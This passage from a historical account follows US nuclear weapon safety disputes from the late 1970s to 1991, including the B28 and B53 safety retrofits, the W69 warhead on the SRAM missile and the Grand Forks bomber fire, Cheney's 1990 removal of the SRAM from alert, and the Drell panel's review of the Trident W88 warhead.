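The departments also stated that the modified bombs still did not meet modern safety criteria, meaning the limits Walske had set in 1968. The B61-5 was the first weapon to meet those limits fully, in 1977. The departments did not explain why the B28 fell short, but the 1979 plan called for one strong link, whereas Fowler had recommended two independent safety devices.

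A 1987 Energy Department study ranked every weapon by concern about safety and control. The unmodified B28FI ranked first, as it had on Brodie's list a decade before, and the version modified with the kit ranked fifth. The ranking is only a rough measure of how much the kit improved accident safety, because it also took account of protection against unauthorized use and the Defense Department did not necessarily agree with it.

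The report to the President also settled, at least officially, an old argument about the B28's safety. In it, both departments stated that before the retrofit they had judged the B28 and B53 to show "unpredictable or undesirable safety behavior" in plausible accidents, and they recorded no significant disagreement with each other. Fowler had written much the same in 1974, but Harold Smith had rejected it for the B28 in his opinion for the Air Force. The departments did not estimate how likely a detonation had been.

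A modified B28 or B53 could still scatter plutonium in a crash, during transport as well as on alert. In 1988 military aircraft carried about 1,000 nuclear weapons with conventional explosive within the continental United States. About 40 percent of these movements were made for the Energy Department, which paid for them, although its predecessor had stopped shipping weapons by air in the 1970s. The department's studies had found that a road accident was about a hundred times less likely to scatter plutonium than an aircraft crash. The Energy and Defense departments agreed to study alternatives to air transport.

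### Twenty months for the B53

The B53 had a much faster retrofit. The bomb went into inactive reserve in 1984, but the Air Force wanted a limited number back on alert aboard B-52s, and it returned to active status in 1987. According to a report by the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy, development of a kit began that February. The Air Force had installed the kits by October 1988, or by the middle of that year according to another passage in the report.

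The B53 kit, which had a single strong link, took about 20 months from the start of development to the last installation, while the B28 program took about nine years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were fewer B53s to modify and Sandia could probably reuse ideas from the B28 design. The Pentagon's 1979 plan already described similar changes for both bombs. Even so, technical difficulty can explain only a small part of the B28's nine years.

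The B53 also undermines the argument that a retrofit is wasted on a bomb near the end of its service. The departments expected to retire it about five years after the work was finished, but they paid for the kit because the Air Force wanted the bomb and had no replacement ready. The B28 had been in the same position since the B77 was cancelled.

Stevens counts only three hardware retrofits from the 1977 plan, presumably those of the B28, the B53 and the B61-1. He adds that the government met the plan's objectives for six weapons over time by changing where it deployed them or retiring them early.

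### Was the retrofit worth its cost?

Cost was the most concrete objection to retrofits. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's technical agency for nuclear weapons, warned that the work "in all probability will reduce funds available for future weapons." This concern was reasonable even on safety grounds. The B83, which eventually replaced the B28, had both ENDS and IHE. If B28 kits had delayed the B83, SAC might have relied for longer on a bomb that was still below standard.

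Schlosser gives Peurifoy's rough figure of $100,000 per weapon and an estimate by the Office of Management and Budget of $360 million for the two bombs that the Air Force used most. Together they imply

$360,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 3,600 bombs.

This number is only a rough guide because the two figures may cover different work. It also seems to be based on the Air Force modifying nearly all the bombs of both types, including those in storage.

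Peurifoy later put the civilian agency's average weapons budget from 1948 to 1989 at $5.1 billion a year in 2010 dollars. If the $360 million estimate was in 1974 dollars, the budget has to be converted to match. Consumer prices rose about 4.4-fold between 1974 and 2010, so the average budget was about $1.15 billion in 1974 dollars, and the retrofit would have cost

$0.36 billion ÷ $1.15 billion ≈ 31 percent of one year's budget.

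This comes to about 3 percent a year when spread over the decade Fowler had proposed. If the estimate was in 1980 dollars, the total falls to about 19 percent of one year's budget. The budget in any one year could have been well above or below the average.

The cost was therefore substantial for the agency that had to pay it, but small next to Air Force spending on the same aircraft. In 1979 the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion to equip B-52s with cruise missiles. The retrofit would have cost about $530 million in 1979 dollars, or roughly 5 percent as much. But the cruise missile money came from the Defense Department's budget, and nobody could simply move it to the Energy Department to pay for strong links.

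The benefit is harder to price, but Palomares offers one figure for the cost of plutonium contamination. In 2015 the United States and Spain agreed to work toward a further clean-up of the site, at a reported cost of 640 million euros, or roughly $750 million. That is about $156 million in 1974 dollars, not counting the original clean-up in 1966. The retrofit cost 2.3 times that amount.

However, this comparison does not apply to the B28, because its retrofit kit would not have prevented the contamination at Palomares. Avoided clean-up costs help justify the B61-7, which had insensitive high explosive, but the case for the B28 kit depends on how likely an accidental nuclear explosion was.

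Suppose that the kits cost *R*, that *n* severe accidents would involve these bombs during the rest of their service, and that a nuclear detonation would cause a loss *L*. If a kit removes nearly all the danger, it pays for itself when the chance of a detonation in each accident, *p*, satisfies

*n* × *p* × *L* > *R*, or *p* > *R* ÷ (*n* × *L*).

The assumed loss includes $20 billion in 1974 dollars for clean-up and property. This is about $100 billion in mid-2010s prices, similar to some estimates for the Fukushima reactor accident. Adding 100,000 deaths valued at $1 million each brings the total to $120 billion. These figures are illustrative, and a detonation at a remote base might kill far fewer people. The table gives the chance of detonation per accident at which the retrofit breaks even.

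| Bombs modified | Cost | Severe accidents | Break-even chance, $20 billion loss | Break-even chance, $120 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | $360 million | 1 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,600 | $360 million | 5 | 1 in 278 | 1 in 1,667 |
| 900, all those on alert | $90 million | 5 | 1 in 1,111 | 1 in 6,667 |

The answer depends mostly on *p*, which nobody knew. If the old bombs already met Walske's limit of one in a million per accident, the expected benefit would have been only $600,000, even assuming five accidents and the larger loss, and the retrofit would have been a waste of money. If the chance was one in a hundred, the expected benefit would have been $1 billion even with the smaller loss. The accident record fit either figure. An official could therefore rationally reject the retrofit on cost only by assuming that the bombs were much safer than anyone had been able to show.

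The number of accidents depends partly on how long the bombs remain in service, which the planners underestimated. In 1977 they expected to replace the B28FI by 1985, but by 1988 the departments planned to retire the last unmodified B28FIs by 1991 and the modified B28s by 1993. The extra years made an early retrofit more valuable and kept unmodified bombs on alert longer.

The calculation leaves out some burdens on the military, including work on the aircraft and the time each bomb spent out of service. It also leaves out reliability. If one new strong link in a hundred failed to close, 36 of the 3,600 bombs would be duds in a war. The case for the retrofit would be stronger if the calculation included the risk that leaders might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack, or the loss of readiness if the government grounded the alert force afterward.

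Modifying only the bombs on alert, the option in the third row of the table, was probably the best choice available in the 1970s. It would have cost much less and still removed most of the danger. The figure of 900 is an assumption, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact number. This option would have required SAC to keep unmodified bombs off its alert aircraft. The Pentagon had imposed that restriction on the B28 and the B61-1 by the end of 1988, but not yet on the W69, the warhead of SAC's short-range attack missile.

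## The W69 warhead on the SRAM missile

At the end of 1988, one type of nuclear weapon on alert aboard American bombers, the W69 warhead of the short-range attack missile (SRAM), still had none of the newer protection against accidental detonation. In 1974, Fowler had recommended retiring or refitting the warhead. Officials expected to keep some W69s in service until 1998.

### The missile and its warhead

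The SRAM was a 14-foot rocket that a bomber could fire at targets up to about 100 miles away. SAC's bombers began carrying it in 1972, mainly to destroy Soviet air defenses on the way to their primary targets. Its warhead had a yield of about 170 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Cheney Grounds Missiles Plutonium-Hazard Study Ordered* (1990), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, 1,500 of the missiles were built between 1971 and 1975, and B-52, B-1B and FB-111 bombers carried them. The Air Force kept secret how many were still deployed in 1990 and how many were on alert.

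Sandia's engineers worried about two kinds of accident. The W69 had no strong links, so in a fire its circuits could fail in the unpredictable ways that Spray had found, and nobody could rule out a nuclear explosion. The warhead also contained conventional high explosive and sat close to the missile's rocket propellant. If a burning aircraft set off either the explosive or the propellant, the blast would scatter plutonium.

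Dealing with both dangers required ENDS, insensitive high explosive and preferably a fire-resistant pit, a core built to contain molten plutonium. In practice that meant a new warhead, so the Pentagon's preference for replacing old weapons instead of refitting them was more reasonable for the W69 than for the B28.

But according to a timeline that Stevens reprints, officials started and dropped several projects for a new missile and one for a minimal upgrade of the W69. They eventually settled on the SRAM II, and full-scale engineering of its warhead, the W89, began in 1988. In their annual report to the President for that year, the Departments of Defense and Energy expected the W89 to begin replacing the W69 in 1993 and to finish in 1998. The W89 could also go on the old missile if the SRAM II was late, though not as soon.

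### The fire at Grand Forks

On the night of 15 September 1980, a B-52 was on alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota when one of its engines caught fire during startup. *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article on the military news site The War Zone, attributes the fire to a fuel strainer that maintenance workers had reassembled incorrectly. Too much fuel reached the engine, and a full wing tank kept feeding the fire. The six crew members escaped, and firefighters took three hours to control the fire.

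The War Zone and Prairie Public's *January 27* (2023), a short history from a regional broadcaster, both report that the bomber carried eight SRAMs and four B28 bombs, though neither gives a source. Wind gusting at 26 to 35 miles per hour blew the flames forward, away from the weapons. Even so, Prairie Public reports that the paint on the bomb bay bubbled and peeled while firefighters sprayed it with water. Calls to SAC and to Boeing, the bomber's manufacturer, produced no useful advice.

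The Air Force told the public that there had been little danger of a thermonuclear explosion. But in a closed session in 1988, Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told a Senate subcommittee that if the wind had blown in almost any other direction, the fire would probably have consumed the aircraft and its weapons. He said the result "in one respect could be probably worse than Chernobyl." When Senator Dennis DeConcini asked whether he knew this from testing, Batzel said yes.

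The two statements are compatible, because the Air Force was talking about a nuclear explosion and Batzel was mainly concerned with plutonium. According to The War Zone's account of his warning, the missiles' motors and conventional explosive would very likely have blown up and contaminated about 60 square miles. Some 70,000 people lived within 20 miles of the fire.

The second figure makes the danger sound greater than the first supports. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers

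π × 20² ≈ 1,257 square miles,

so a plume of 60 square miles would have covered about 5 percent of it. Far fewer than 70,000 people would have been under the plume unless it reached the city of Grand Forks. The exclusion zone around Chernobyl in Ukraine covers about 1,000 square miles. Batzel's comparison is fairer if he meant how long plutonium lasts, since half of it remains after some 24,000 years. Tests could have told him how the missile would behave in a fire, but not where the wind would have carried the plutonium.

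The bombs posed a different danger. Prolonged heat could have shorted two wires near the B28's casing and armed the bomb, according to Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons analyst quoted by The War Zone. Sandia had been warning about this kind of failure, but nobody knew how likely it was. The Grand Forks fire is therefore strong evidence that a loaded bomber could burn on alert, but weaker evidence that its weapons would have produced a nuclear explosion.

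A second fire at the base showed how much the wind had mattered in the first. In January 1983 a B-52 carrying no nuclear weapons burned and exploded there, killing five maintenance workers.

Four days after the first Grand Forks fire, a fatal explosion destroyed the Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The Titan II carried a different warhead, and the accident had no direct bearing on the W69. SAC later changed how alert crews started their engines, which addressed how the Grand Forks fire had started but did not change the SRAMs.

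### Unanswered letters

On 26 February 1988, Peurifoy, by then a Sandia vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programs at the Energy Department, asking him to arrange for the Nuclear Weapons Council to visit Sandia for a briefing on the older weapons. The council had replaced the Military Liaison Committee in 1986. The Pentagon's research director chaired it, and the other two members were the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a representative of the Energy Department. According to Stevens, Wade never replied.

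Less than three weeks later Irwin Welber, Sandia's president, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the department's undersecretary. Salgado agreed that the concern was serious and that someone should already have briefed the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. He then named Wade, who had not answered Peurifoy, as the right person to act.

In 1988, Wade exchanged letters about the W69's safety with Robert Barker, who held Cotter's old post as the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy. Stevens calls the exchange evasive but does not quote the letters. The National Security Archive repeats this judgment, but its source is Stevens. Stevens also writes of a "Wade-Barker faction" and notes that the two men had worked together in Livermore's nuclear testing program. This is weak evidence that they agreed to suppress the issue. They may have believed that the decision to develop the W89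 had resolved it.

Officials at the top of the government knew about the W69, and the annual report to the President for 1987 had already raised concern about older weapons on alert bombers. But Sandia lacked a meeting where someone with the power to take the missile off alert would have to decide whether to do so.

Theodore Dobry, a safety official at the Energy Department, had been complaining internally that the department's procedures for nuclear weapons were inadequate. Stevens disliked Dobry's ideas, which relied on the probability calculations that Sandia's safety staff distrusted. Stevens thought the investigation of the *Challenger* space shuttle accident had given Dobry a convenient argument for an outside review. The department hired a contractor, Pacific Sierra Research, and Gordon Moe, one of the company's senior officers, led the study.

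Moe's panel was supposed to examine how the department managed weapon safety, but the W69 became its main example. In July 1988 it recommended that:

- senior Energy Department officials take more direct responsibility for weapon safety;
- the department chair the Nuclear Weapons Council when it discussed safety;
- the council set up a separate committee on weapon safety;
- officials keep both secretaries fully informed.

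The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) quotes the panel's closing warning that attention to safety had "waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the issues.

The panel was not independent of Sandia. Peurifoy was its technical adviser, Brodie was its executive secretary, and Stevens, by then a consultant to Peurifoy, drafted a list of topics for it to discuss. These ties do not make its conclusions wrong, but they gave anyone at the Pentagon who already doubted Peurifoy reason to see the panel as another way for him to make the same argument.

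Peurifoy also wanted to establish that Sandia had given enough warning. On 1 March 1989 he arranged for a board of Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had properly told the government about its concerns. Jim Ney, who had succeeded Stevens as head of the safety department, presented the B28FI, the W69 and the more modern W80 to the board. The board found that Sandia had met its obligations and had sometimes gone outside normal channels to do more. The lawyers were not neutral, since they worked for Sandia, but their findings would have been useful after an accident.

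Shortly before he left at the end of that month, Welber signed a letter about the government's failure to deal with the remaining safety problems. His staff had addressed the draft to the undersecretary. Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, to preserve good relations with the office immediately above Sandia, but nobody answered it. His choice was understandable, since his laboratory depended on that office, but he had already raised the subject with the undersecretary in person, and Wade had done little since.

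### Glenn and Watkins

On 26 April 1989, Senators John Glenn and Jeff Bingaman spent half a day at Sandia. Stevens calls the visit a stroke of luck and writes that Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for Bingaman's re-election, but Bingaman had already been re-elected the previous November. Peurifoy's briefing interested Glenn, who asked whether James Watkins, the retired admiral who had just become Secretary of Energy, had heard about the problem. Glenn said he would soon visit a nuclear materials plant in South Carolina with Watkins and would bring it up.

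Stevens believes this broke the barrier that had kept the information from both secretaries, though he does not report what Glenn said to Watkins or whether they spoke. Personnel changes could also explain what followed, since Watkins was new and Wade left his acting post in June, but the timing supports Stevens. Sandia had spent more than a year trying to bring the problem to senior officials, and less than 12 weeks after Glenn's visit, Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had both been briefed.

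The Energy Department rehired Moe to give it. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend, but Peurifoy was on vacation in Texas. According to Stevens, Peurifoy's superior refused to approve a travel advance, and Al Narath, who had succeeded Welber as president, wanted Peurifoy at a management meeting that day. Narath gave way after some discussion. He had opposed the first retrofit proposal in 1974, but this may have been an ordinary scheduling conflict.

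The briefing took place on 13 July 1989. In their next report to the President, the Departments of Defense and Energy called the creation of a weapon safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council a significant result. Moe had recommended such a committee a year earlier. The SRAM was on the committee's initial list of subjects.

The Pentagon kept most of the power on this committee. By Stevens's count, the Defense Department's members outnumbered the Energy Department's five to one, and Barker was one of the two chairmen. Barker also wrote the terms for a special study of the SRAM. He required the engineers to estimate numerical probabilities for an accident's consequences, although the Energy Department had long held that the older hardware was too unpredictable for such estimates. The department's representative on the joint safety group for the missile had already given a minority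 opinion that the system did not meet safety standards.

Barker had good reasons for his requirement, though Stevens disapproved of it. Cheney would have to weigh the danger of keeping the missile on alert against its military value, and the lack of any estimate of that danger had weakened Sandia's case since 1974.

### What the President was told

The annual report to the President for 1988 did not appear until September 1989. When Sandia's staff tried to include the W69, Stevens writes, they met "a wall of resistance" from junior officers working for Barker and Wade. In the finished report, the Departments of Defense and Energy nevertheless stated that the SRAM was the only weapon system on bomber alert without an improved safety subsystem, and that its safety was "of great interest and concern to both departments."

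Watkins was probably responsible. In a Washington Post story reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1990), unnamed officials said he had insisted that a safety report to President George H. W. Bush include the concerns of the weapons laboratories' directors. The story does not identify the report, but its description fits the one for 1988.

The executive summary did not explain that bombers were standing alert with a warhead that worried both departments, so a busy President could still have missed this. It claimed that officials had acted on all the concerns raised the year before, and mentioned the W69 only as a weapon that the W89 would replace. According to the Post, Bush received a briefing on the SRAM's problems in January 1990.

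The departments were much franker in the report for 1989, which Cheney and Watkins both signed. The Energy Department had concluded it could no longer verify that certain older weapon systems met the Defense Department's safety standards. Those standards required "positive measures" to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and the Energy Department now held that rules and procedures could not fully make up for missing safety features in the warhead.

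The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy also wrote that they wanted to remove the W69 from service but had no replacement. Development of the W89 had slipped by a year because of problems with the SRAM II missile and cuts in funding to fit it to the B-1B. Even with priority funding, there would not be enough SRAM IIs until the late 1990s.

This assumed that SAC had to keep the missile on alert until it had a replacement. The departments did not explain why the bombers could not stand alert without it. The war plans, which were secret, may have contained a military reason.

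### The Air Force's reply

The Air Force had several reasonable arguments for keeping the missile where it was. It had reviewed the SRAM in 1989, and the Joint Chiefs then approved changes to how crews handled it. In the Roanoke Times story, an Air Force spokesman called the missile "a safe weapon system" and said the new procedures would preserve its safety. The details were secret, but in the report that Watkins also signed, both departments accepted that the Air Force's restrictions had reduced the risk significantly. SAC had also improved firefighting at its bases since 1980.

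The accident record also supported the Air Force's position. The House Armed Services Committee's otherwise critical report praises the services for their care with nuclear weapons and notes that no accident had scattered plutonium since SAC stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968. By the late 1980s, the SRAM was the last older weapon on bomber alert without improved detonation safety, and its replacement was in development. Without SRAMs, a bomber might have had more trouble reaching its targets.

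Better procedures made a fire less likely, and better firefighting made it less likely to reach the weapons, but neither changed how the warhead would behave if it did. The Grand Forks fire began with a maintenance mistake on an alert bomber and burned for hours while firefighters were on the scene.

The coming replacement was also a weaker argument than it sounded, because the last W69s were not due to leave until 1998. John Nuckolls, who had succeeded Batzel at Livermore, told reporters in May 1990 that the odds of an accident involving the missiles were much less than one in 100. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) does not say what period he had in mind. If he meant a single year, and the chance *q* stayed the same for the eight years from 1990 to 1998, the chance of at least one accident would be

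1 − (1 − *q*)⁸.

The risk is about 0.8 percent if *q* is 1 in 1,000, and about 7.7 percent if *q* is 1 in 100, an upper limit that Nuckolls thought much too high. It would be lower if the Air Force began replacing the missiles in 1993. An official who thought the missiles essential to deterring a Soviet attack could accept a risk of 0.8 percent, but that was a large risk to take for a small military advantage.

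### May and June 1990

The laboratory directors raised concerns about the safety of the arsenal in February 1990, but these concerns drew wide public attention only in May. Between 23 and 29 May, R. Jeffrey Smith of the Washington Post published six articles about the safety of the SRAM, an artillery shell and the Navy's W88 warhead.

The first article appeared on the same day that the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the directors. According to the Los Angeles Times, Narath told the senators that he wanted the missiles' exposure reduced, and Nuckolls and Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, agreed. Hecker's support carried particular weight because his laboratory had designed the warhead. (Stevens names Batzel as Livermore's witness that spring, but Nuckolls was director by then.)

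Senator James Exon, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, said that any reasonable person would conclude the government should act "with all haste." John Tuck, the undersecretary of energy, told the committee that the government was moving toward taking the missile off alert, but he wanted to wait for the safety study due in June. The Post reported that the directors' recommendation was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments.

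Stevens writes that on 25 May Smith reported that the Defense Department had decided to leave the missile on alert. According to The War Zone, Cheney met the next day with Watkins, Joint Chiefs chairman General Colin Powell, and senior Air Force officers.

On 8 June Cheney ordered the Air Force to take the SRAMs off its alert bombers until the safety studies were finished. In a statement quoted by the Roanoke Times, he called the order a precaution and said that the missile "poses no safety hazards to the public." He said he had acted after talking to Watkins and the three directors and receiving "additional information", which he did not describe. The bombers stayed on alert with their bombs and longer-range missiles. Cheney took the SRAM off alert even though he had no replacement for it.

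Some officials still did not accept Sandia's technical case. In mid-June Moe was so frustrated with them that Stevens and Howard Stump, another former Sandia manager, were urgently asked for more examples of past disputes between the laboratory and the services. Stevens added a section on why competent people could reach very different estimates of the danger from the same evidence.

The special study appeared in July. By Stevens's account, the Energy Department's representative had argued without numbers that the missile was not safe enough, and the study's numbers confirmed it. Stevens does not give the probabilities. Sandia's risk specialists did major parts of the work, so the study was not fully independent of the laboratory. But they followed Barker's instructions and used a method Boeing had developed for the Air Force, which made the result hard for the Pentagon to dismiss.

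On 9 December 1990 Cheney made the ban permanent without waiting for the SRAM's planned replacement, the SRAM II. The ban applied to loading SRAMs on alert bombers in peacetime and did not retire the missile. In September 1991 Bush ended bomber alert altogether and canceled the SRAM II.

### Who persuaded Cheney

Stevens calls the common view that the laboratory directors brought about the decision "nonsensical". He reports secondhand that the directors felt they had been "caught cold" and that Narath later said he had been "blindsided". He gives most of the credit to Peurifoy's persistence, Moe's briefings, Glenn's chance visit and a leak to the press. The Post's description of the testimony as impromptu partly supports him, since it suggests the directors had not planned a public campaign.

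But the laboratory directors' testimony could still have influenced Cheney's decision, even if they hadn't planned it to. Cheney listed his discussions with them among the reasons for his order. A public recommendation from the heads of all three weapons laboratories was also much harder for him to ignore than one from a Sandia vice president. Stevens worked for both Peurifoy and Moe during these years, and he may have undervalued people who joined the argument late.

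Nuclear Watch New Mexico's summary of a tribute to Peurifoy credits two scientific reviews and "one journalist's expose", along with years of briefings. The War Zone gives more weight to the Senate hearings and the release of Batzel's closed testimony. Neither account includes any explanation from Cheney beyond his short public statement.

The dates suggest that publicity was decisive in the final weeks. Cheney heard the technical case in July 1989 but left the missile on alert for almost eleven more months. He took it off alert 16 days after the directors testified, although officials had said they were waiting for a study that was still unfinished. Publicity was probably not the only reason, since the unspecified "additional information" may have been new and important, and removing the missile mattered less militarily as the Cold War ended. The work of Peurifoy and Moe had also made the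 decision easier, because by the time the articles appeared, Cheney's own department had already stated in writing that it wanted to get rid of the W69.

Moe left Pacific Sierra Research and went back to university. Stevens believes that Moe's campaign against the SRAM had displeased the military clients the firm depended on, though he offers no direct evidence. Moe later returned to the firm as an ordinary staff member. Peurifoy retired from Sandia in April 1991, four months after the permanent ban.

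## The Drell panel and the Trident W88 warhead

Congress arranged an outside review of the stockpile before the Washington Post published its articles on the SRAM in May 1990. After the laboratory directors raised safety concerns at a House hearing on 27 February, Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked three physicists to look into them. The Senate Armed Services Committee joined the request. The physicists could not easily be dismissed as Sandia's allies. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel. Charles Townes of Berkeley had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster had run both Livermore and the Pentagon's research office.

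On 3 May Aspin and his colleagues asked Watkins to give the panel full access to the Energy Department, its laboratories and any studies in progress, and Watkins promised full cooperation. The panel visited the Navy's Trident submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, and the SAC base at Minot, North Dakota, but had no time to see Army weapons in the field. The government kept the chapter on individual weapons secret, so outsiders can check only part of the panel's reasoning.

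### What the panel found

The House Armed Services Committee published the panel's report in December 1990. At the start of that year, 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) and 25 percent had insensitive high explosive. The panel wrote that the weapons without ENDS did not meet the established safety criteria, and that there were "no technical reasons" to delay correcting this. It blamed the Pentagon's policy of prioritizing the production of new weapons over changes to old ones.

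In 1985, a presidential task group under William Clark had complained of the same delay. The Drell panel quotes the group, which found it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984 although the technical means to improve safety had existed since 1973. This supports Schlosser's date for the start of the B28 retrofit.

The panel called ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive" and explained why it needs two strong links. Tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand accidents. With two links, the chance that both fail is

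10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

which is the Walske limit. The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently, so one closes on a coded signal from the crew and the other on a sign of flight, such as spin. This is probably why the B28 and B53 kits, with one strong link each, fell short of the standard.

The panel also found that older computer models had underestimated the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads. Until about 1987, computers could model an accidental explosion only in two dimensions, and new three-dimensional calculations showed the risk was higher. Officials had therefore made some safety decisions in good faith using overly optimistic calculations.

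The panel wanted every weapon to have ENDS, and every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft to also have IHE and a fire-resistant pit. It argued that taking weapons like the SRAM off alert was not enough, because crews would load them again in a crisis, when everyone was under great stress.

### Who should have to prove what

The panel's main criticism of the review process was about the burden of proof. It argued that in a dispute, officials should have to show that a weapon is safe "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe." Under this rule, Sandia's opponents could no longer have relied solely on the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation, as they had for sixteen years.

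The Drell panel wrote that nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million for every possible accident, so a strict reading of the rule would disqualify every weapon. It advised finding the largest sources of risk and designing them out.

It made seven recommendations about the process:

- set up a "red team" for each weapon system, with members from both departments, to look for dangers that the designers had missed;
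- create an advisory committee on safety and security that reports directly to both secretaries;
- give more rank and a narrower job to the officials in charge of nuclear weapons in each department;
- let a civilian hold the Energy Department post that included chairing the new weapon safety committee;
- have the Energy Department's member chair the Nuclear Weapons Council on safety matters, as Moe had recommended;
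- train newly appointed officials for about a month;
- issue a joint policy on correcting the existing stockpile, and have the laboratories compete to design the safest possible warheads.

Most of these dealt with conflicts of interest. The service that used a weapon chaired its safety group and usually supplied most of the group's members. The weapon safety committee's chairman was a one-star admiral, and some of its other members had two stars, so he might have had to risk his career to press an objection. The panel therefore barred a weapon's developers from its red team and let the team take disagreements it could not settle to the secretaries.

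The panel also wanted the three laboratory directors to have a formal right to see both secretaries about exceptional safety matters. With that right, Welber would not have needed to depend on Wade in 1988 and 1989.

Despite long delays in other cases, the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells in 1990 after learning of a serious safety problem. The panel called this response exemplary.

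### Why the W88 had conventional explosive

The panel singled out the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II (D5) submarine missile, which could carry eight of them. The W88 had enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) from the start, while Sandia was still arguing for it in older bombs. But in 1983 officials chose conventional high explosive for the W88 instead of insensitive high explosive (IHE).

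The Senate Armed Services Committee urged in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use insensitive high explosive. In 1983 the Defense and Energy departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless military requirements made the smaller size and weight of conventional explosive necessary. The exception was easy to justify for a shell that had to fit a 155-millimeter gun. The D5 had more room, and the panel wrote that the missile's designers could have chosen either explosive.

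IHE contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs roughly 1.5 times as much of it to get the same energy. The panel described three ways in which the missile could have absorbed the extra weight and bulk:

- keep eight warheads and the full range, but reduce the yield of each by a modest amount;
- keep eight warheads at full yield, but give up perhaps 10 percent of the range;
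- keep the full range and yield, but carry seven warheads instead of eight.

The Navy wanted the maximum range with a full load. Range matters to a submarine because it determines how much ocean the submarine can hide in while staying within reach of its targets. If that area grows with the square of the range, a 10 percent cut leaves

0.9² = 0.81,

or a loss of about 19 percent. Coastlines and the positions of the targets would change the figure, but the loss would be real. Carrying seven warheads would have cost 12.5 percent of the missile's load. These were substantial penalties for a force that was meant to survive a Soviet attack and strike back.

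The decision also depended on a technical judgment that IHE would add very little safety, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea. This argument was weaker than the one about range, because isolation limits how many people an accident can hurt but does not make an accident less likely.

### The accident that worried the panel

To fit three rocket stages into a submarine, the D5's designers put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. All three stages used a high-energy propellant, known as class 1.1, that can detonate. A composite propellant, class 1.3, catches fire about as easily but is very hard or perhaps impossible to detonate. The panel gave these approximate figures, which came from Livermore:

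| | Conventional explosive | IHE | Class 1.1 propellant | Class 1.3 propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that will detonate it (ounces) | 0.001 | More than 4 | 0.001 | More than 350 |
| Shock pressure needed (kilobars) | 20 | 90 | 30 | No threshold established |
| Smallest diameter that sustains a detonation (inches) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | More than 40 |

By these measures the D5 had a propellant almost as sensitive as conventional explosive, right beside warheads that contained conventional explosive. The Navy also loaded the missiles into its submarines with the warheads already attached. The panel was concerned about the following sequence:

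1. During loading, an accident such as a drop detonates the third-stage motor.
2. Fragments of the motor hit the sides of the casings that hold the warheads.
3. The impacts set off the conventional explosive in one or more warheads.
4. The explosion scatters plutonium and possibly produces a nuclear yield.

ENDS would not interrupt this sequence, because no electrical signal is involved. One-point safety might not be enough either, since the fragments could strike at several points.

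Nobody had good estimates for these steps. If *a* is the chance that a loading accident detonates the motor, *b* the chance that the motor then sets off a warhead's explosive, and *c* the chance that this produces a significant nuclear yield, the chance of a nuclear yield per accident is

*a* × *b* × *c*.

If, for illustration, *a* is 1 in 100 and *b* is 1 in 10, then one loading accident in a thousand would scatter plutonium, and meeting a limit of one in a million would require *c* to be no more than 1 in 1,000. The panel wanted experiments to replace guesses like these. It estimated that detonation of the explosive in one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometers downwind, at a clean-up cost of half a billion dollars or more. A fire without an explosion would contaminate about one square kilometer.

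Using the safer propellant in the third stage alone would have reduced the missile's range by only 100 to 150 nautical miles, which the panel put at less than 4 percent of the maximum. That implies a maximum range of at least 3,750 nautical miles, so the 10 percent reduction from using IHE would have been at least 375. The Navy could also load the missile first and attach the warheads afterward, which would remove the danger of this particular accident without any redesign.

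The panel expected arms control to reduce the range lost by using insensitive high explosive (IHE). If a treaty led the Navy to put fewer warheads on each missile, a missile with the safer propellant and with IHE and fire-resistant pits in its warheads might fly even farther than the existing one.

The government also had an unusual chance to reconsider the design, because its shutdown of the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium pits, had interrupted W88 production while the Navy still had relatively few of the warheads. The panel asked whether the country should resume production of the same design or use the pause to redesign the missile. Nobody had yet worked out how much a redesign would cost, how much delay it would cause, or how well the existing design met the standards, so the panel left the question open and recommended an immediate policy review.

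### Kidder's alternative

By then, warhead safety had become part of the debate over nuclear testing. In July 1990 Brent Scowcroft, the President's national security adviser, told members of Congress that the recent revelations showed why testing had to continue. Senator Edward Kennedy and four colleagues asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, to review the Drell panel's analysis and estimate how many tests the safety improvements would require.

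In his July 1991 *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder agreed that ENDS and IHE were the two most important safety features. He estimated that putting both into every warhead that officials planned to keep beyond 1995 would take about 80 nuclear tests. If the government retired its older weapons sooner, the number would fall to about 20. Adding fire-resistant pits would take roughly 20 more tests in either case.

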